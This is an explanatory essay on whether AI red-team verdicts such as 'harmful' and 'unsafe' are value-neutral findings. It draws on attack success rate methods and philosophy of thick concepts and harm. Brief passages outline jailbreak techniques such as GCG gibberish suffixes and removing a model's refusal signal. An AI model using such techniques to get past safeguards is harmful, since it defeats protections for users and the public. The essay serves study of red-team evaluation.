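# Are AI red-team safety verdicts value-neutral findings or value judgements?

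## What does a red-team verdict say, and what would make it value-neutral?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find out how it fails. The name comes from war games in which American planners set a "blue team" against an enemy "red team". Computer security specialists adopted the term for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a network, and AI developers borrowed it from them. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes an AI red team as a group of testers who try to "break" a model by getting it to produce unwanted outputs. In a typical exercise, the testers learn what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly with different strategies to make it do those things.

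Someone must then decide whether the attack worked. In network security this is usually easy, since the attacker either got in or did not. But a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, returns text, and someone has to judge whether that text is harmful, unsafe, or a successful attack. This judgement, the verdict, might be a plain finding of fact, like a word count, or it might contain a value judgement, as perhaps all verdicts do. The answer depends largely on what "value-neutral" means, because the phrase has at least four meanings and a verdict can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

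*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a large early exercise at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant, and collected 38,961 attacks. They asked the workers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". After each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated from 0 to 4 how well they had made the assistant say something bad. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, calling it "a complex and subjective concept", and let the workers decide for themselves what it meant.

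### From one request to a published rate

Reading every reply by hand is slow, so most later studies use software to decide the verdict. The set-up in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is a good one to follow step by step.

A red-team test starts with a request that the model should refuse, such as one for a fake news story. Wan and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests that many red-teaming researchers reuse. A tester can send the request unchanged or use an attack. One attack in the study, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to the end of the request, and the string often looks like gibberish. Another attack alters the model itself by removing the internal signal on which its refusals depend.

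Judging the model's response requires a criterion, the stated or implied standard that an output must meet to count as harmful. A lax criterion might count any response that is not a refusal, while a stricter one might count only text that could plausibly hurt somebody.

Whoever or whatever applies the criterion is the evaluator. It can be a person, or a program that searches the response for 37 refusal strings, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "unethical", and counts the attack as a success if it finds none of them. The list also includes "never" and "is not", so the program would count bomb instructions as a refusal if they included a safety tip that began with "never" in lower case. Other studies use a trained classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe. Others prompt a general-purpose language model to judge the response.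 Wan and colleagues tested prompts of this kind, including one with a couple of sentences requesting a harmfulness rating from 1 to 5 and another that lists fourteen factors, from animal abuse to incitement.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the criterion, s, from the evaluator, J. Both take a response R to a request P and return 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Testers want to know the result of s but rarely have direct access to it, so they run J instead. The two results can differ because of a simple error that reflects no theory of harm. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, the classifier counted some responses as successful attacks even though they contained only the marker a model uses to end its text.

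Some evaluators return a score instead of a yes or no, so testers need a cut-off. With the 1-to-5 prompt, Wan and colleagues counted any score of 3 or more as a success, while other researchers count only the maximum. A response that scores 4 is therefore a successful attack under the first cut-off and a failed one under the second.

The attack success rate is the average of all these ones and zeros:

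ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that in jailbreaking studies (a jailbreak is a prompt or other trick that gets round a model's training to refuse), n counts attack goals. The attack success rate is therefore the share of goals that the testers met, not the share of attacks that worked, and it can depend heavily on how many tries the testers allow themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one study that sampled 392 responses for each request and in effect scored a success if the best of them succeeded. With the same model and evaluator, a request that has a 1% chance of working on any single try has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, of working at least once in 392 tries.

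The last step is the published claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released with the model in September, gives an overall "harmless response rate" of 94.67% for developers who use the model directly and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds its own instructions to the model. The rate is the share of harmful requests, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, to which the model's response "did not facilitate the requested harm". Subtracting it from 100% gives an attack success rate, which is about 5.3% when developers use the model directly. OpenAI gives a similar figure for its model GPT-6 Astra, which refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

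Chouldechova and colleagues imagine one jailbreak with a success rate of 0.65 and another with a rate of 0.40. The evaluator undoubtedly counted more successes for the first, and they call this a descriptive statement. Concluding that the first jailbreak is superior is an evaluative claim, and supporting it requires reasons to think that the success rate captures what "superior" should mean. The same applies to calling one model "safer" than another.

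Three responses from Wan and colleagues' study will serve as test cases from here on. In the first, a model under attack is asked to write fake news. It writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that the story is false. In the second, the model agrees to give bomb-making instructions but then gives a recipe for sauce. In the third, the model answers another fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Evaluators can reach different verdicts on all three.

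### Words that describe and words that evaluate

The broadest distinction philosophers draw here is between descriptive words, such as "square", "gold" and "wombat", and evaluative words, such as "good", "bad", "right", "wrong" and "ought". The line between them is surprisingly hard to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* suggests that we may not be able to do much better than make a long list of the words most people would call descriptive and count everything else as evaluative.

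An evaluative word is thin if it barely describes what it evaluates, as with "bad", and thick if it also describes it substantially, as with "selfish". Someone who calls an act selfish normally criticises it, but also implies that the person put herself ahead of others to some degree. "Cruel", "rude" and "courageous" are thick too. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), though R. M. Hare had drawn much the same line in 1952 between "primarily" and "secondarily" evaluative words. Williams described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". For example, the fact that an act would be cruel usually gives someone a reason not to do it, and whether it would be cruel depends on what the act is like.

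The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives an example close to a red team's work. Saying that a man committed murder seems to state a fact that a court can establish on evidence, but it also condemns him in a way that "he killed someone" does not. Whether "harmful" and "unsafe" are words of this kind is a separate question.

The claim that evaluations are not facts conflates two contrasts that philosophers keep apart. People often rely on this claim to argue that, because "harmful" is an evaluative word, a verdict of harm cannot be a factual finding.

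The contrast between "is" and "ought" goes back to David Hume. Philosophers usually state it as the claim that, trivial cases aside, no valid argument leads from purely non-evaluative premises to an evaluative conclusion. Suppose a red team establishes that a response gives working instructions for a bomb. That alone does not show that the model should have withheld the response. The conclusion also requires the premise that models should not give out bomb instructions. Almost nobody would dispute that premise, but it is evaluative, and it usually comes from the red team's criterion. The gap between these two kinds of statement does not imply that evaluative statements cannot be true, and it can exist even if values turn out to be a special sort of fact.

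The contrast between fact and value is a stronger claim. Traditional non-cognitivists hold that a word like "good" does not pick out any property, and that people use such words to express attitudes, to commend or to condemn. The Internet Encyclopedia calls this the strong distinction. It also describes a weak distinction, on which evaluative words may still commend and condemn but may state facts too, and "descriptive" just means "not evaluative". Someone who accepts only the weak distinction can hold that "harmful" is entirely evaluative and that a verdict of harm is still true or false. This position is easier to explain for moral realists, who think that some evaluative statements are true whatever anyone thinks of them, than for expressivists, who think that such statements chiefly express attitudes or plans.

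Some philosophers dispute the gap between "is" and "ought". Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that nobody can consistently accept that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect and deny that it is rude. To call a remark rude is to condemn it, so here a description seems to be enough for an evaluation. The common reply, modelled on one by Hare, applies the same reasoning to "lewd", a word that many people reject. If Foot's reasoning is sound, "this is an overt sexual display" should entail "this is lewd", and therefore "this is bad in a certain way". Yet plenty of people accept the description and see nothing to condemn. This reply is good but perhaps not decisive, because refusing to call something lewd does not make it false that it is lewd, just as a dried plum is still a prune when the person eating it dislikes the word "prune". If "harmful" worked as Foot thought "rude" did, a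 sufficiently full description of an output could settle the verdict with no extra premise about what models ought to do.

### Four senses of "value-neutral"

When somebody says that a red-team verdict is value-neutral, or denies it, they may have any of four things in mind.

Calling a verdict value-neutral may be a claim about its meaning. A word or phrase is neutral in this sense if it expresses no evaluation. "Contains the phrase 'I cannot'" is neutral, while "cruel" is strongly evaluative.

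Or they may be talking about application, meaning what determines which outputs the word covers. If non-evaluative features of the outputs are enough to determine this, the word is neutral in application, even if people also use it to condemn. Foot's description of rudeness would make "rude" neutral in this way if it fitted every rude remark and no others, though her own argument requires only that it fit no others. "Rude" would still be a criticism, but one could list every rude remark without criticising anybody.

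Neutrality in competence is about whether an evaluator can apply the word correctly, including to new cases, without grasping why anyone cares. John McDowell raised this question in 1981 by imagining an outsider to a community who could not enter, even in imagination, into the sexual morality behind its word "chaste". McDowell thought that such a person could not predict what the community would call chaste next. The question matters in practice to red teams because checking responses against a list of refusal phrases involves no understanding of why harm matters. A word could also be neutral in application without being neutral in competence. People could tell water from other liquids long before anyone knew that it was H2O, and "harmful" might likewise match some non-evaluative pattern that no evaluator has found or could use.

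Finally, a verdict is neutral in choice if the people who designed the test picked the criterion, the requests and the cut-offs without making value judgements. This depends on how the test was set up, so inspecting the outputs will not reveal it.

An example from Chouldechova and colleagues shows that a criterion can be neutral in meaning, application and competence even though adopting it is a value judgement. A red team could, in principle, count an output as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". Chouldechova and colleagues call this definition precise but terrible. It is neutral in meaning because saying that an output contains the word doesn't condemn it. It is neutral in application because the text settles every case. It is neutral in competence because a one-line program can apply it without error, and applying it requires no understanding of safety. But using it as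 a standard of undesirable behaviour involves a view, in this case an absurd one, about what is worth preventing. The definition is surely terrible, as they say, but nobody could find that out by checking the program's work more carefully.

Suppose this team runs a thousand requests, finds the word "hibiscus" in thirty responses and reports that "3% of outputs were unsafe". Each of the thirty findings is factual, but readers will take "unsafe" to mean that something was wrong with those outputs. The team could instead report that "3% of outputs contained the word 'hibiscus'", which would be accurate but useless to anyone worried about safety. If the team also picked the word at random from a dictionary, no judgement about what is harmful would have guided that choice either, but the test would measure nothing that matters.

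The list of refusal phrases is a more sensible criterion with the same structure. A program can check for the phrases without assessing harm. Researchers chose this criterion because they took the absence of a refusal as a sign of harmful output. Chouldechova and colleagues report that other researchers increasingly question that assumption.

### The case on each side

Those who regard verdicts as plain findings can point to the way companies define their measures. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main measure for difficult conversations is the "safe completion" rate, which checks that the model's response and actions are not disallowed under OpenAI's own safety policies. Taken literally, such a verdict is a conformity claim, stating that an output meets or breaches a named criterion and leaving open whether the criterion is any good. Somebody who finds the policy prudish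 or far too lax can still agree that an output breaches it, much as a tax inspector can find that a return breaks a rule she thinks unfair. Values shaped the policy before the verdict was reached, and people can debate them separately. Chouldechova and colleagues also allow this reading where a regulation or company policy governs, since they are willing to think of s as an expert's ruling on whether a response violates it. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so older scores are generally not comparable with new ones. A defender of neutrality would see that as a reason to publish the policy version next to the score, but would still consider the score a finding.

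Many of the people who do or study red teaming, by contrast, think it involves value judgements. Wan and colleagues hold that judging harm takes "contextual and normative choices". CSET calls red teaming "highly subjective", because a company must first predict its model's effects on the world, and those predictions shape who joins the red team, what they look for and which harms get priority. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that social values and disciplinary priorities shape a practice that people often present as technical safety work. Anthropic's grading fits this view. In one scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Many responses of this type actively discouraged drug use, but the evaluation still flagged them for their procedural detail, since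 Anthropic keeps its grading "deliberately conservative" in order to see more kinds of possible failure. A nurse at a needle exchange might well have passed them. In a separate test, on covert influence campaigns, Anthropic counts partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful even when the model doesn't finish the task, so somebody had to decide how much help is too much. The definition of a harmless response, one that did not facilitate "the requested harm", gives a grader little guidance because it uses the word "harm" without explaining it.

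## Are "harmful" and "unsafe" evaluative words?

A verdict is neutral in meaning only if the words in it express no evaluation. "Harmful" seems evaluative and "did not refuse" seems neutral, but impressions of single words can mislead. Most people are pleased when a day is sunny, yet "sunny" only describes the weather. Philosophers of language therefore test how a word behaves in whole sentences. They devised these tests for words like "cruel" and "chaste", but anyone can apply them to the words in a red-team report.

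### Testing the words by ear

The simplest test is to call something by the word, deny that it is bad, and see whether the result sounds contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who says that mocking an insecure person is cruel but "not bad in any way" for it. This sounds wrong, which is some evidence that "cruel" partly means that something is bad. "This reply is harmful and not bad in any way" also sounds wrong, as does the same sentence with "unsafe". "The model did not refuse, and that was not bad in any way" sounds fine, because the request may have been harmless, such as one for a pancake recipe.

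"Toxic", a common label in content moderation, seems evaluative in one use but not in another. A pharmacologist can call a drug toxic to tumour cells and mean it as good news, but a moderator who called a comment toxic and then denied that it was bad would need to explain what they meant. "Harmful to" can also describe something welcome, as when a gardener is glad that a spray is harmful to aphids. The spray is still bad for the aphids, so "harmful" seems to convey that something is bad for someone or something, which is a weaker claim than saying it is bad overall. Red-team reports usually leave out the "to", so readers have to work out whether the output is supposed to be bad for the user, a third party or the public.

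The gardener example does not show that "harmful" is neutral. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on thick concepts, Brent Kyle points out that what counts as "bad in any way" depends on the conversation. Ebenezer Scrooge could call somebody generous and not good in any way without sounding confused, because generosity isn't a relevant way of being good in his conversations. Similarly, the welfare of aphids usually isn't relevant when gardeners discuss what is bad.

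Another test puts the word into negations, questions and conditionals. None of "Isolde isn't chaste", "Is Isolde chaste?" and "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan" implies that Isolde is chaste. Yet people who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" tend to avoid all three. The word therefore seems to convey praise even in sentences that don't call anyone chaste.

Critics of a verdict use "harmful" to deny it, as they would with an ordinary factual word. Someone who finds a company's rules on erotic fiction prudish will readily say "that story isn't harmful", or ask who it is supposed to harm, but may not want to say that the story isn't lewd, since this seems to grant that lewdness would be a fault. This test of whether critics will use a word doesn't settle much for "harmful", though, because it relies on people who reject the values behind the word, and hardly anybody thinks that harm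 is fine. More people object to "toxic", and those who think moderators use it to police blunt speech may well avoid even asking whether a comment is toxic.

The last test is whether a speaker can take the evaluation back. "The reply was harmful, but I'm not saying anything negative about it" sounds contradictory, or at least needs explaining, while "The model did not refuse, but I'm not saying it did anything wrong" does not. Readers of a red-team report will take a non-refusal as a failure, but they infer this from the setting. The evaluation in "harmful" becomes easy to take back once the speaker names a criterion. "The reply was harmful under the company's policy, but I see nothing wrong with it" is coherent because the speaker is making a conformity claim and leaving the evaluation to the company.

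### Where the evaluation sits

Foot argued that "rude" follows from a neutral description, so it matters how such a word expresses criticism. Hare's original reply used an ethnic slur where later versions use "lewd". By Foot's reasoning, Hare thought, anyone who accepts that a man is a native of Germany should also accept that he is a "kraut", which is a term of contempt, and therefore despise him. Hare explained that people who don't share the contempt say "German" instead. Both words state the same fact about the man, but only "kraut" expresses contempt. He thought "rude" worked the same way. English has no neutral equivalent for it, but a speaker can make one with scare quotes or a certain tone of voice.

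Philosophers call an evaluation "detachable" if a neutral expression could state the same proposition without it. If the criticism in "rude" is detachable, Foot's inference establishes only the neutral proposition and does not bridge the gap between "is" and "ought". "Harmful" has no obvious neutral equivalent. "Contains working bomb instructions" covers only some harmful outputs, and in the more general "leaves somebody worse off", the word "worse" is itself evaluative. Philosophers who debate separability disagree about whether a neutral equivalent is possible even in principle.

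On the semantic view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as the most widely accepted, the evaluation is part of the word's truth-conditions, the conditions that must hold for a sentence to be true. "This reply is harmful" is then true only if the reply is bad in some way. On a pragmatic view, the sentence can be true even if the reply is not bad in any way, because the evaluation comes from how people use the word.

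The difference between the semantic and pragmatic views affects how people should disagree about a verdict. Suppose a nurse sees nothing bad in the replies about safer injection that Anthropic's evaluation flagged. On the semantic view, she should say the verdict "harmful" is false. On a pragmatic view, she could accept it as true and reject only the criticism that comes with it.

Those who prefer a pragmatic view disagree about how a word like "chaste" conveys an evaluation. The evaluation may be a presupposition, something the speaker takes for granted, as "I don't regret going to the party" takes for granted that the speaker went. But listeners normally accept what a speaker presupposes, and people who object to "chaste" won't accept the praise. Or it may be a conventional implicature, like the contrast that "but" suggests in "Shaq is tall but agile". Speakers can't easily suspend that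 contrast, though, whereas many people hear nothing odd when a speaker calls Isolde chaste and leaves open whether chastity is good. A conversational implicature is easier to suspend. The listener works it out from context, as when a caller asks for Bob, hears that he is in the shower, and gathers that he can't come to the phone. But conversational implicatures mostly disappear in negations and questions, and the praise in "chaste" does not.

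Pekka Väyrynen proposes that the evaluation is normally "not at issue". Somebody who calls a stump speech unhinged is mainly describing the speech. The criticism is background that the speaker takes for granted, without assuming that the audience agrees. Listeners infer it because they know that people who use the word usually disapprove of what they are describing. This would explain how someone can say that a carnival was fun but not lewd, and hope that it will be lewd next year. If "lewd" meant "bad in a certain way", she would be hoping for something bad.

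Kyle replies that a sentence can contain two evaluations. "It is good that Sue is moral" calls something good and also takes for granted that Sue is moral. "It is not good that Sue is moral" still takes for granted that she is moral, but this does not remove "good" from the first sentence's truth-conditions. "Chaste" might work this way too.

"Harmful" seems to support the semantic view better than "chaste" does, mainly because people who reject a verdict of harm usually say it is false. But Väyrynen's account fits a table of attack success rates fairly well, because the table's main point is how many outputs the evaluator put in each category, and the disapproval is in the background.

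### What happens when people take an evaluation back

Most of these arguments rely on philosophers' own sense of what sounds odd. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested whether other English speakers hear the same contradictions. They recruited 868 people online and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a training round. Participants read sentences in which a speaker, Sally, said something and then took part of it back, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy". They then rated whether Sally contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

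Four of the seven groups read sentences with thick words, which were either positive or negative and described either behaviour or character. For comparison, one group read sentences in which Sally took back something that followed from the meaning of her words, and two read sentences in which she took back a conversational implicature.

| What Sally took back | Example | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
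| Part of a word's meaning | A couch is furniture | 7.33 |
| Criticism of behaviour | "rude" | 7.29 |
| Criticism of character | "rude" | 7.21 |
| Praise of character | "friendly" | 6.22 |
| Praise of behaviour | "friendly" | 5.98 |
| Implicature that depends little on context | Zoe ate "some" of the cookies, so not all | 3.04 |
| Implicature that depends on context | The chocolate is good value, so we should buy it | 2.70 |

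Taking back the criticism in a negative thick word sounded about as contradictory as saying that a couch isn't furniture, and the differences between the negative groups and the first comparison group were not statistically significant. "Cruel" scored 8.05 when it described behaviour, while "honest" scored only 5.12. When Willemsen and Reuter pooled the positive and negative words, the ratings were slightly but significantly lower than for meaning, and far higher than for either type of implicature. The results didn't exactly match either the semantic prediction or the conversational-implicature prediction, but they were much closer to the semantic one.

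Willemsen and Reuter (2020) found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with 205 participants, reported in *Separability and the Effect of Valence*. Negative thick words averaged 7.17 and positive ones 5.81. To test whether the negative words were simply stronger, they asked 399 other people how good or bad it is to behave in each way, and the positive words were rated as stronger. They favoured the explanation that social norms make people reluctant to let a speaker take back a criticism, because criticism can damage somebody's reputation. In the later paper they were more cautious, and described separating these norms from the meanings of the words as a serious unsolved challenge.

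The results count against the view that thick words convey evaluation by conversational implicature, but they are weaker evidence against the other pragmatic views, since presuppositions and conventional implicatures are also hard to take back. It is unclear what the results imply for Väyrynen's view, because Willemsen and Reuter classed it as a presupposition view in 2020 and as a conversational-implicature view in 2021.

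Neither experiment included "harmful" or "unsafe". All the thick words in the 2021 experiment described people or their behaviour, and a chatbot's reply has no reputation to damage. If social norms explain part of the high ratings for "rude" and "cruel", people might find it somewhat easier to take back the criticism in "harmful". This would be easy to test. *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, by Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, instead uses large collections of text to separate evaluative adjectives from descriptive ones such as "narrow" and from ones that people merely associate with value, such as "sunny". The method relies partly on "truly" and "really", which often bring out the evaluative side of an adjective. "Truly" sounds natural in "a truly harmful reply" but not in "a reply that truly did not refuse".

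### What is harm?

If "harmful" is evaluative, a theory of harm should show what the evaluation consists of. The most widely accepted theory, the counterfactual comparative account, holds that an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened.

Applied to a chatbot, this account separates causing harm from being likely to lead to it, a distinction that verdicts often blur. Bomb instructions leave nobody worse off until somebody uses them, so "harmful" usually means that an output is likely to lead to harm, and the verdict is partly a forecast. The model that agreed to explain bomb-making and then gave a recipe for sauce probably harmed nobody, because its answer left the user no worse off than a refusal would have.

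The account has trouble with some simple cases. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses the philosopher Ben Bradley's example of Batman dying of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Likewise, if a fraudster could have got the same script from another chatbot a minute later, the first chatbot's reply would count as harmless.

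In another case, Batman thinks about giving Robin some golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although Batman seems only to have failed to do him a favour. A chatbot that refuses to answer a patient's medical question raises the same problem. Bradley concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with more coherent notions.

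Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), distinguished harm as a setback to someone's interests from harm as a wrong, which is an unjustified and inexcusable violation of someone's rights. The two often occur together but need not. A chatbot that helps a customer write a scathing and accurate restaurant review may cost the owner money without wronging him. Someone who walks across a neighbour's field without permission may wrong her without setting back any of her interests. Feinberg thought that the harm principle, which limits what the law may forbid, should cover only setbacks that are also wrongs. If a red team uses "harmful" in this sense, its verdicts involve judgements about rights that an estimate of the restaurant's losses can't settle.

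### A formula for harm

Computer scientists have tried to make the counterfactual account precise enough for machines to use. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm that an action causes by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action. For outcomes that one can list, their definition is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

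Here a is the action, x is the context and y is the actual outcome. The default action is ā, and y′ is an outcome it might have produced. P is the probability that ā would have produced y′, given what actually happened. The utility function U scores how well each outcome satisfies the affected person's preferences. The formula takes the amount by which she would have been better off under the default, ignores cases in which she would have been worse off, and adds up the results weighted by their probabilities.

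Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a trial that only counts survivors would show no difference between them. Harm is measured against no treatment, with survival worth 1 and death worth 0. Treatment 1 does no harm, because it kills nobody who would have lived. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived without it, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

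The answer changes with the default. Suppose treatment 1 is already standard care and a hospital is considering switching to treatment 2. If treatment 2 kills patients regardless of how well they would have done otherwise, 80% of the people it kills would have lived under standard care. Its expected harm therefore rises to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, although the treatment itself is the same. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the natural default for judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice for judging a negligent doctor. For a chatbot's reply, the default could be a refusal or whatever the user would have found with a search engine. The reply may look much less harmful compared with the search results than with a refusal.

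Beckers and colleagues object to measuring harm against a default action. If a doctor follows the guidelines and her patient has a very rare allergic reaction to the drug, the formula gives zero harm because she took the default action, though she clearly harmed the patient. They instead use a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome counts as harmful. On their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves her below that level and if taking that action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. They also use a more refined theory of causation, which gives the right answer about Batman's heart attack.

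The default utility also gives the right answer about the golf clubs, as long as Robin's default is not to have them. If Batman were a professional golfer who bought Robin, his caddy, a set every season, the default would plausibly change, and Batman would harm Robin by keeping the clubs. Similarly, a customer who doesn't tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but perhaps not in a European country where waiters don't expect them. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and regard this flexibility as an advantage. They write that whether an event harms someone depends heavily on the utility function and the default, so anyone who says that harm occurred must justify both choices.

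The list of possible actions matters too. In one of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash with a stationary car, and injures its passenger, Bob. If its only options were to swerve or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, since doing nothing would have been worse for him. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If he is right and the model includes this option, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle this dispute, but it shows that the dispute is about which actions the model should include.

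*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a more recent definition that is shorter but needs the same kind of inputs. The definition compares a decision with a baseline decision, using a utility that is either 0 or 1.

### Relative or evaluative?

These inputs do not by themselves make harm evaluative. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, but measuring it is not a value judgement. A utility function can record what somebody prefers, which is a fact about her psychology. Once the utility function, the default and the causal model are fixed, the amount of harm can be calculated, and two people with opposite values should get the same number. "Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 relative to no treatment, counting only survival" is as neutral in meaning as a statement about speed.

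The comparison with speed fails when people leave the inputs out, because the default they rely on can be morally wrong, unlike a frame of reference. For example, someone who denies that a regular customer in New York harms the waiter by never tipping is arguably mistaken about what the waiter can fairly expect. Setting the default at whatever usually happens, to keep values out, would imply that a man who beats his wife every Friday does not harm her this Friday, because he leaves her no worse off than usual. To avoid this result, the default has to reflect what people are entitled to, or at least some standard of a decent life, and both are evaluative.

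The choice of utility function raises the same issue. Beckers and colleagues usually use the preferences of the person affected, but suggest that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, it may be right to use the parent's view of what is good for the child. They also suggest that people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life because they disagree about the default. So calling something "harmful relative to these inputs" can be neutral, but calling it simply "harmful", as red-team reports nearly always do, implies that the inputs were suitable.

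### Are risk and safety natural quantities?

"Unsafe" might still be a better candidate for a neutral word, because engineers measure risk. A common approach in risk analysis multiplies the probability of a harmful event by its severity and treats the result as a natural quantity that scientists can estimate. Something is then safe if its risk is low enough. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for Phil-RISK, a research project on the philosophy of risk, sums up this position as "either the bridge is safe to pass or it is not". An opposing camp, mostly in the social sciences, regards risk as subjective or socially constructed, with no facts about it beyond what individuals or cultures believe.

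The philosopher Niklas Möller rejects both positions. He argues that risk and safety are thick concepts that no natural measure fully captures. Suppose two factories each have an estimated one-in-a-million chance per year of a fatal explosion, but one estimate comes from decades of records and the other is an engineer's guess about a new design. Multiplying probability by severity gives the same risk for both, but few people would call the factories equally safe. Or suppose two plans for storing waste have the same expected number of deaths, but one puts all the danger on a single village that gains nothing from it. Möller thinks that how risky or safe something is depends partly on how well we know the probabilities and on who bears the harm.

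A risk analyst can reply that these are further quantities, and that a better formula would include them. But somebody would have to decide how much uncertainty is as bad as one expected death, and they couldn't work that out by measuring the factories more carefully. The analyst could instead leave "risk" as the plain product and put all the evaluation into deciding which risks are acceptable. This is tidier and makes some statements about risk neutral, but "unsafe" would still be evaluative, because it implies that the risk is too high. The product also includes the severity of harm, which needs a utility function and a default like any other measure of harm.

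Phil-RISK reached much the same conclusions as Möller, including that the evaluative side of risk does not threaten its objective side. CORDIS compares risk and safety to moral concepts such as justice rather than to natural ones such as water or electrons, but describes many evaluative concepts as more robust than subjective opinion. That description seems right for most red-team verdicts. Whether bomb instructions would work depends on chemistry, not on anyone's values. A tester who called the sauce recipe unsafe because she mistook it for an explosive would be wrong, whatever her views on bombs.

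### Can a technical term replace the evaluative one?

Researchers who want to avoid an evaluative word can define a technical one in its place, as psychologists have tried to do with "intelligence". In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) regard intelligence as a thick concept because calling people intelligent praises them and is also meant to describe their abilities. They compare IQ tests with the benchmarks that AI researchers use to rank models, and argue that neither can be value-neutral.

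Some psychologists have proposed studying only g, a statistical factor that captures how far people who do well on one mental task also do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li object that g, which looks like a neutral replacement for intelligence, covers only the most general of the three levels of ability that psychologists study. At the middle level, which includes working memory, researchers disagree about how many kinds of ability there are and what to call them. A test's uses also shape what it measures. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed the first IQ test in 1905 to help institutions identify pupils with learning difficulties, and British schools later used intelligence tests to sort children into more and less academic streams. Psychologists often judge a test by whether it predicts outcomes that people consider important, and deciding which outcomes are important is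 a value judgement.

This argument is more convincing about what researchers choose to measure than about what their terms mean. Values clearly influence which tasks go into an intelligence test, but saying that somebody has a high g is not, strictly, praise. It becomes praise when readers take "g" to mean "intelligence", as they usually will, since intelligence is what psychologists wanted to measure. "Attack success" is a similar technical term. Strictly, it means only that an output met the evaluator's criterion, but few people would read a table of attack success rates if they didn't think the successes were harmful.

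## Can the factual part of "harmful" be separated from the evaluation?

Defining a technical term such as "attack success" does not change what "harmful" means. A red team that wanted neutral verdicts could instead try to split "harmful" into a description that an evaluator can check and a condemnation that readers can accept or reject, and report only the description as a finding. Philosophers have argued since the early 1980s about whether thick words can be split this way. They usually discuss "courageous", "cruel" and "chaste", but most of their arguments apply to "harmful" too.

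### The two-part analysis

The simplest way to separate description from evaluation goes back to Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* explains that, on their view, calling something by a thick word means that it has certain purely descriptive qualities and that the speaker approves or disapproves of it because of them. Simon Blackburn offered a similar analysis in 1984. This approach works well for "kraut", the slur in Hare's reply to Foot, because whether the word applies to someone depends only on whether they are German.

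Someone can think that "harmful" has a factual part and an evaluative part whether or not they think that verdicts of harm state facts. Non-cognitivists such as Stevenson, Hare and Blackburn need some split of this kind because they think that evaluating is a different activity from describing. Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore thought that moral judgements express beliefs, but Elstein and Hurka (2009) point out in *From Thick to Thin* that they also analysed thick concepts as thin ones combined with description.

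On the two-part analysis, "this output is harmful" might mean "this output names a dangerous product, lists the ingredients and gives the steps in order, and I disapprove of it". The disapproval would be part of the word's meaning but wouldn't affect which outputs the word covers. A grader who didn't share the disapproval could check for the three features and reach the same verdicts as one who did.

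### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell's "disentangling" argument of 1981 is the best-known objection to this analysis. It has two premises:

1. If the meaning of a thick word consists of an evaluation and a neutral description that fits exactly the things the word covers, then an outsider could learn what the word covers without understanding the evaluation.
2. No outsider could do that.

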